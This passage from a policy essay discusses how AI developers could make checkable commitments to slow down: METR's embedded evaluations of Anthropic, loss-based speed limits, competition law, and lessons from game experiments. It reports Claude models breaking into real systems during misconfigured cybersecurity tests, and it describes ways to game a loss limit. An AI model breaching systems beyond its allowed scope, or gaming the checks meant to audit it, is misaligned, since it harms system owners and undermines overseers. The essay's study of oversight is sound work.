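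Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A reader can therefore trust that review more than the arrangement behind it, since a company with a veto could block a review with worse findings.

METR then gained much closer access. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The private report was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it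 plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The gap between "less than 2" and "about 2" matters because commitments take effect at thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had a reason to resolve that doubt in its own favour. In May, METR (2026) had also judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

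The public still cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that the details could help other developers go faster. An AI company may therefore be unable to prove that it is moving slowly without revealing information that would help its competitors speed up. Players in the Monash arms race faced a similar problem, since they could not show restraint without also showing weakness.

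An evaluator who sees everything but publishes only conclusions can avoid this problem, somewhat as a mediator does. But when Casella and colleagues tested a mediator, players became more truthful and peace did not become more frequent. A confidential evaluator may have similar limits, since rivals still have to believe the conclusions and act on them.

Preparing for an inspection can uncover violations too. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling files for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and a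 second found no further case as serious as the first four. If every first-pass flag had led to a penalty, almost all the penalties would therefore have been for false alarms.

These break-ins are also examples of accidental defection. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but someone had configured them wrongly. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of this mistake and not of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to Calvin's list. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma in Nottingham, most such explanations were false. Reliable evidence about intentions worked better, and outside investigators with access to transcripts could sometimes provide it.

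In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can play this role. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic plans to use evaluators from several organisations, which would make it less dependent on one group's judgment but would not stop it from withdrawing access.

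The evaluators also need specific claims to check. Cotra, who works with METR, argues that companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could show to be true or false. An inspector can count missiles, but has no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies do seem willing to be inspected together, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the wider pilot that became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). When all rivals are inspected at the same time, none has to worry about being the only one whose weaknesses outsiders can see.

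### Choosing a limit that rivals can check

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed what the existing promises lack, a common number. Developers would agree on limits that they would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text in the first stage of training. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … , *p*ₙ, its loss per token is

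−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

A lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

Pachocki also published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used the data to calculate that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki expected new, transformative capabilities when loss reached 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would have taken about eleven months to fall through that range at the earlier rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one. The whole fall could happen between two reports from an inspector who reported every six months, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, long delays of this kind can make restraint fail.

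Pachocki accepted that the data OpenAI shared would give competitors a clearer picture of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Twelve days later, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and described this as responding in kind. Some pairs in the early disarmament experiments began to cooperate in much the same way, with one player taking a small risk and the other reciprocating. However, a developer gives up much less by publishing a curve than by slowing down, and in the experiment by Yoder and Haynes, restraint was weak evidence of a player's motives when the player gave up little.

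The two companies' losses per token are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60, and only the second appears to break a limit that forbids losses below 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, provided everyone uses the same text.

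A company could also cheat deliberately. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing one is infinite, and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but there are probably subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues think auditors might have to read the training code and data, and run extra training to bring out hidden abilities. They also want a third party to settle disputes, because Pachocki did not say who would.

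Even an accurate limit on loss would leave developers much room to race. After the first stage of training, models go through reinforcement learning, which improves their skills without changing the loss from the first stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. He reports Anthropic's concern that if only the first stage were limited, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning and could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

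A long agreement could become fragile if companies develop methods they have not yet used. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that broke the limit after months of quiet research could advance very quickly. In the repeated contests, a player gained the same amount from cheating whichever round they cheated in. Under a limit on loss, the gain would grow for as long as the agreement lasted, so the agreement would need tighter monitoring over time. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because delay is useful, but would prefer to limit the research as well.

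A limit on computing power would have a different weakness. Inspectors could count a company's chips, but if they knew nothing else, they could badly misjudge what it was building, because better methods have driven most of the recent progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan writes that public estimates of their computing power have typically been too high.

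Other proposals would reveal more about how companies work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on all leading developers to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the public three measures: how much research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company uses its computing power. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" between nations that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

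| Proposal | What it could make visible | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Published loss curves | How fast base models are improving | Everyone, including rivals |
| Common limits with auditors | Whether a model has crossed the limit, and how the company trained it | The result to all who agree to the limits, the details only to auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | Safety practices, incidents and internal evidence | Evaluators, and the public where the company allows it |
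| Anthropic's three measures | The role of AI in research, oversight of agents and use of computing power | Everyone, including rivals |
| Manchester Compact | Risks, incidents and the results of independent checks | Probably governments, and perhaps the public |

The second and third proposals have an advantage for an agreement among rivals because they separate evidence of compliance from evidence of strength. This separation may be useful because, in the models by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that knew exactly how close the race was sometimes took more risks than teams that did not.

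### Competition law

An agreement among companies to slow down could be illegal. Competition law in the United States and the European Union prohibits many agreements in which rivals limit what they produce, because these agreements usually harm customers. Amodei treats common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress as parts of the same plan, but warns that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

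The price-fixing experiment by Andres and Bruttel suggests how the law could weaken a safety agreement without prohibiting it. Prices rose when players named a specific price, but indirect conversation had no detectable effect. Lawyers who want to avoid any appearance of collusion would probably advise executives to discuss only general principles. Companies might then meet often without agreeing on anything precise enough to check.

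Under a simple antitrust exemption, companies could use talks about safety to divide markets or keep out new competitors. In the drug industry, payments between companies that settled their disputes left patients paying more. A government could avoid the question of an exemption by setting the limit itself. Rivals would not have to agree with each other, and the limit would also bind companies that preferred not to join an agreement. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself, but the Trump administration has so far favoured self-regulation.

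### Can results from the laboratory carry over?

The main argument for applying these experiments to AI developers is that they face similar incentives. Each company can gain by moving faster, and all may lose if everyone does. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. The main effects also appeared in more than one game. Free conversation reduced arming in Birmingham, preventive wars in Nanjing, and overuse of a shared resource in the experiments by Ostrom and colleagues. Fines without conversation achieved little in two separate resource experiments. An effect that appears under such different rules is more likely to reflect something general about people who are tempted to break a promise.

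Failures in the laboratory may be more informative than successes. The students in Nanjing knew every payoff, but many still fought early wars even when they could make binding offers. If people struggle to agree on terms under those conditions, companies that disagree about the size of the risks will probably struggle too. When chat succeeds between two students, it shows that talk can work, but talk may still fail among six companies.

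Most of the experiments had only two players, which makes the results on repeated play look too hopeful. Suppose *n* equal players compete for a prize *V* in a lottery contest. Each expects *V*/*n* under a truce and *V*/*n*² in the one-round equilibrium. A player who cheats gains almost *V*(*n* − 1)/*n* at once and then loses *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² in every later round. The gain roughly equals the loss from *n* later rounds, so the truce can hold only if the continuation probability is at least *n*/(*n* + 1). That threshold is 0.67 for two players, but it would be 0.86 for the six signatories of the White House accord. However, more players can help with penalties, because uninvolved companies could judge a dispute between two others.

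Small stakes distort the results in both directions. A student in Khan's experiment gave up at most £1 by keeping a promise, while a company might give up billions, so the experiments probably overstate how far people will keep promises that cost them money. But when stakes are small, people also lose little money by acting out of spite. In the side-payment experiment, responders turned down binding offers worth far more to them than fighting. A board with a duty to shareholders would find such a refusal harder to justify, so binding settlements could work better among companies than among students.

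Companies also differ from students because many people take part in their decisions. In the experiment by Cason and colleagues, teams that could talk among themselves spent almost twice as much as silent teams. Results from pairs of individuals may therefore understate how hard companies will compete. Dissenting staff could make companies compete less, especially if they can leave for a rival or speak in public, which the students could not do.

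In nearly all the games, players knew the payoffs, or at least the odds. AI developers do not know how likely a disaster is, how much safety work would reduce that risk, or how much the winner would gain. This mainly weakens findings that depend on a well-chosen number, such as the size of a fine or of a binding offer, and real agreements that rely on such numbers will probably work less well than the experiments suggest. The effect on restraint is less clear, because uncertainty about a rival's motives can spread fear, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, but uncertainty about who is ahead can make a leader less willing to take risks. In the laboratory AI race, people hardly responded to the level of risk even when they knew it.

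The experiments also leave out governments, which could change the results either way. A government can turn a non-binding promise into law, so experiments with cheap talk understate what is possible. But governments compete with each other. All six signatories of the accord are American, and Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If Chinese developers stay outside an agreement, American ones may think their own restraint helps China. Two-player treatments cannot test for this problem, because a two-player agreement leaves nobody out. The White House has taken steps, which Amodei welcomed, to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help each side explain an accident, although the Nottingham players believed such explanations only when cooperation was worth enough to both.

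The most serious difference is that an AI developer might gain a permanent lead, while most of the repeated contests let a loser start again on equal terms. Amodei fears that AI which improves its own successors could advance faster than people can control it, and the same process might give one company a permanent lead. In the two-player truce, a one-in-three chance of eliminating the rival is enough to make cheating worthwhile, however long the game might last. Nobody knows the equivalent chance for AI, but the higher it is, the less reassuring the findings on repeated dealings are. A company that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead soon is like the declining player in Nanjing, who has the most reason to act before the balance shifts.
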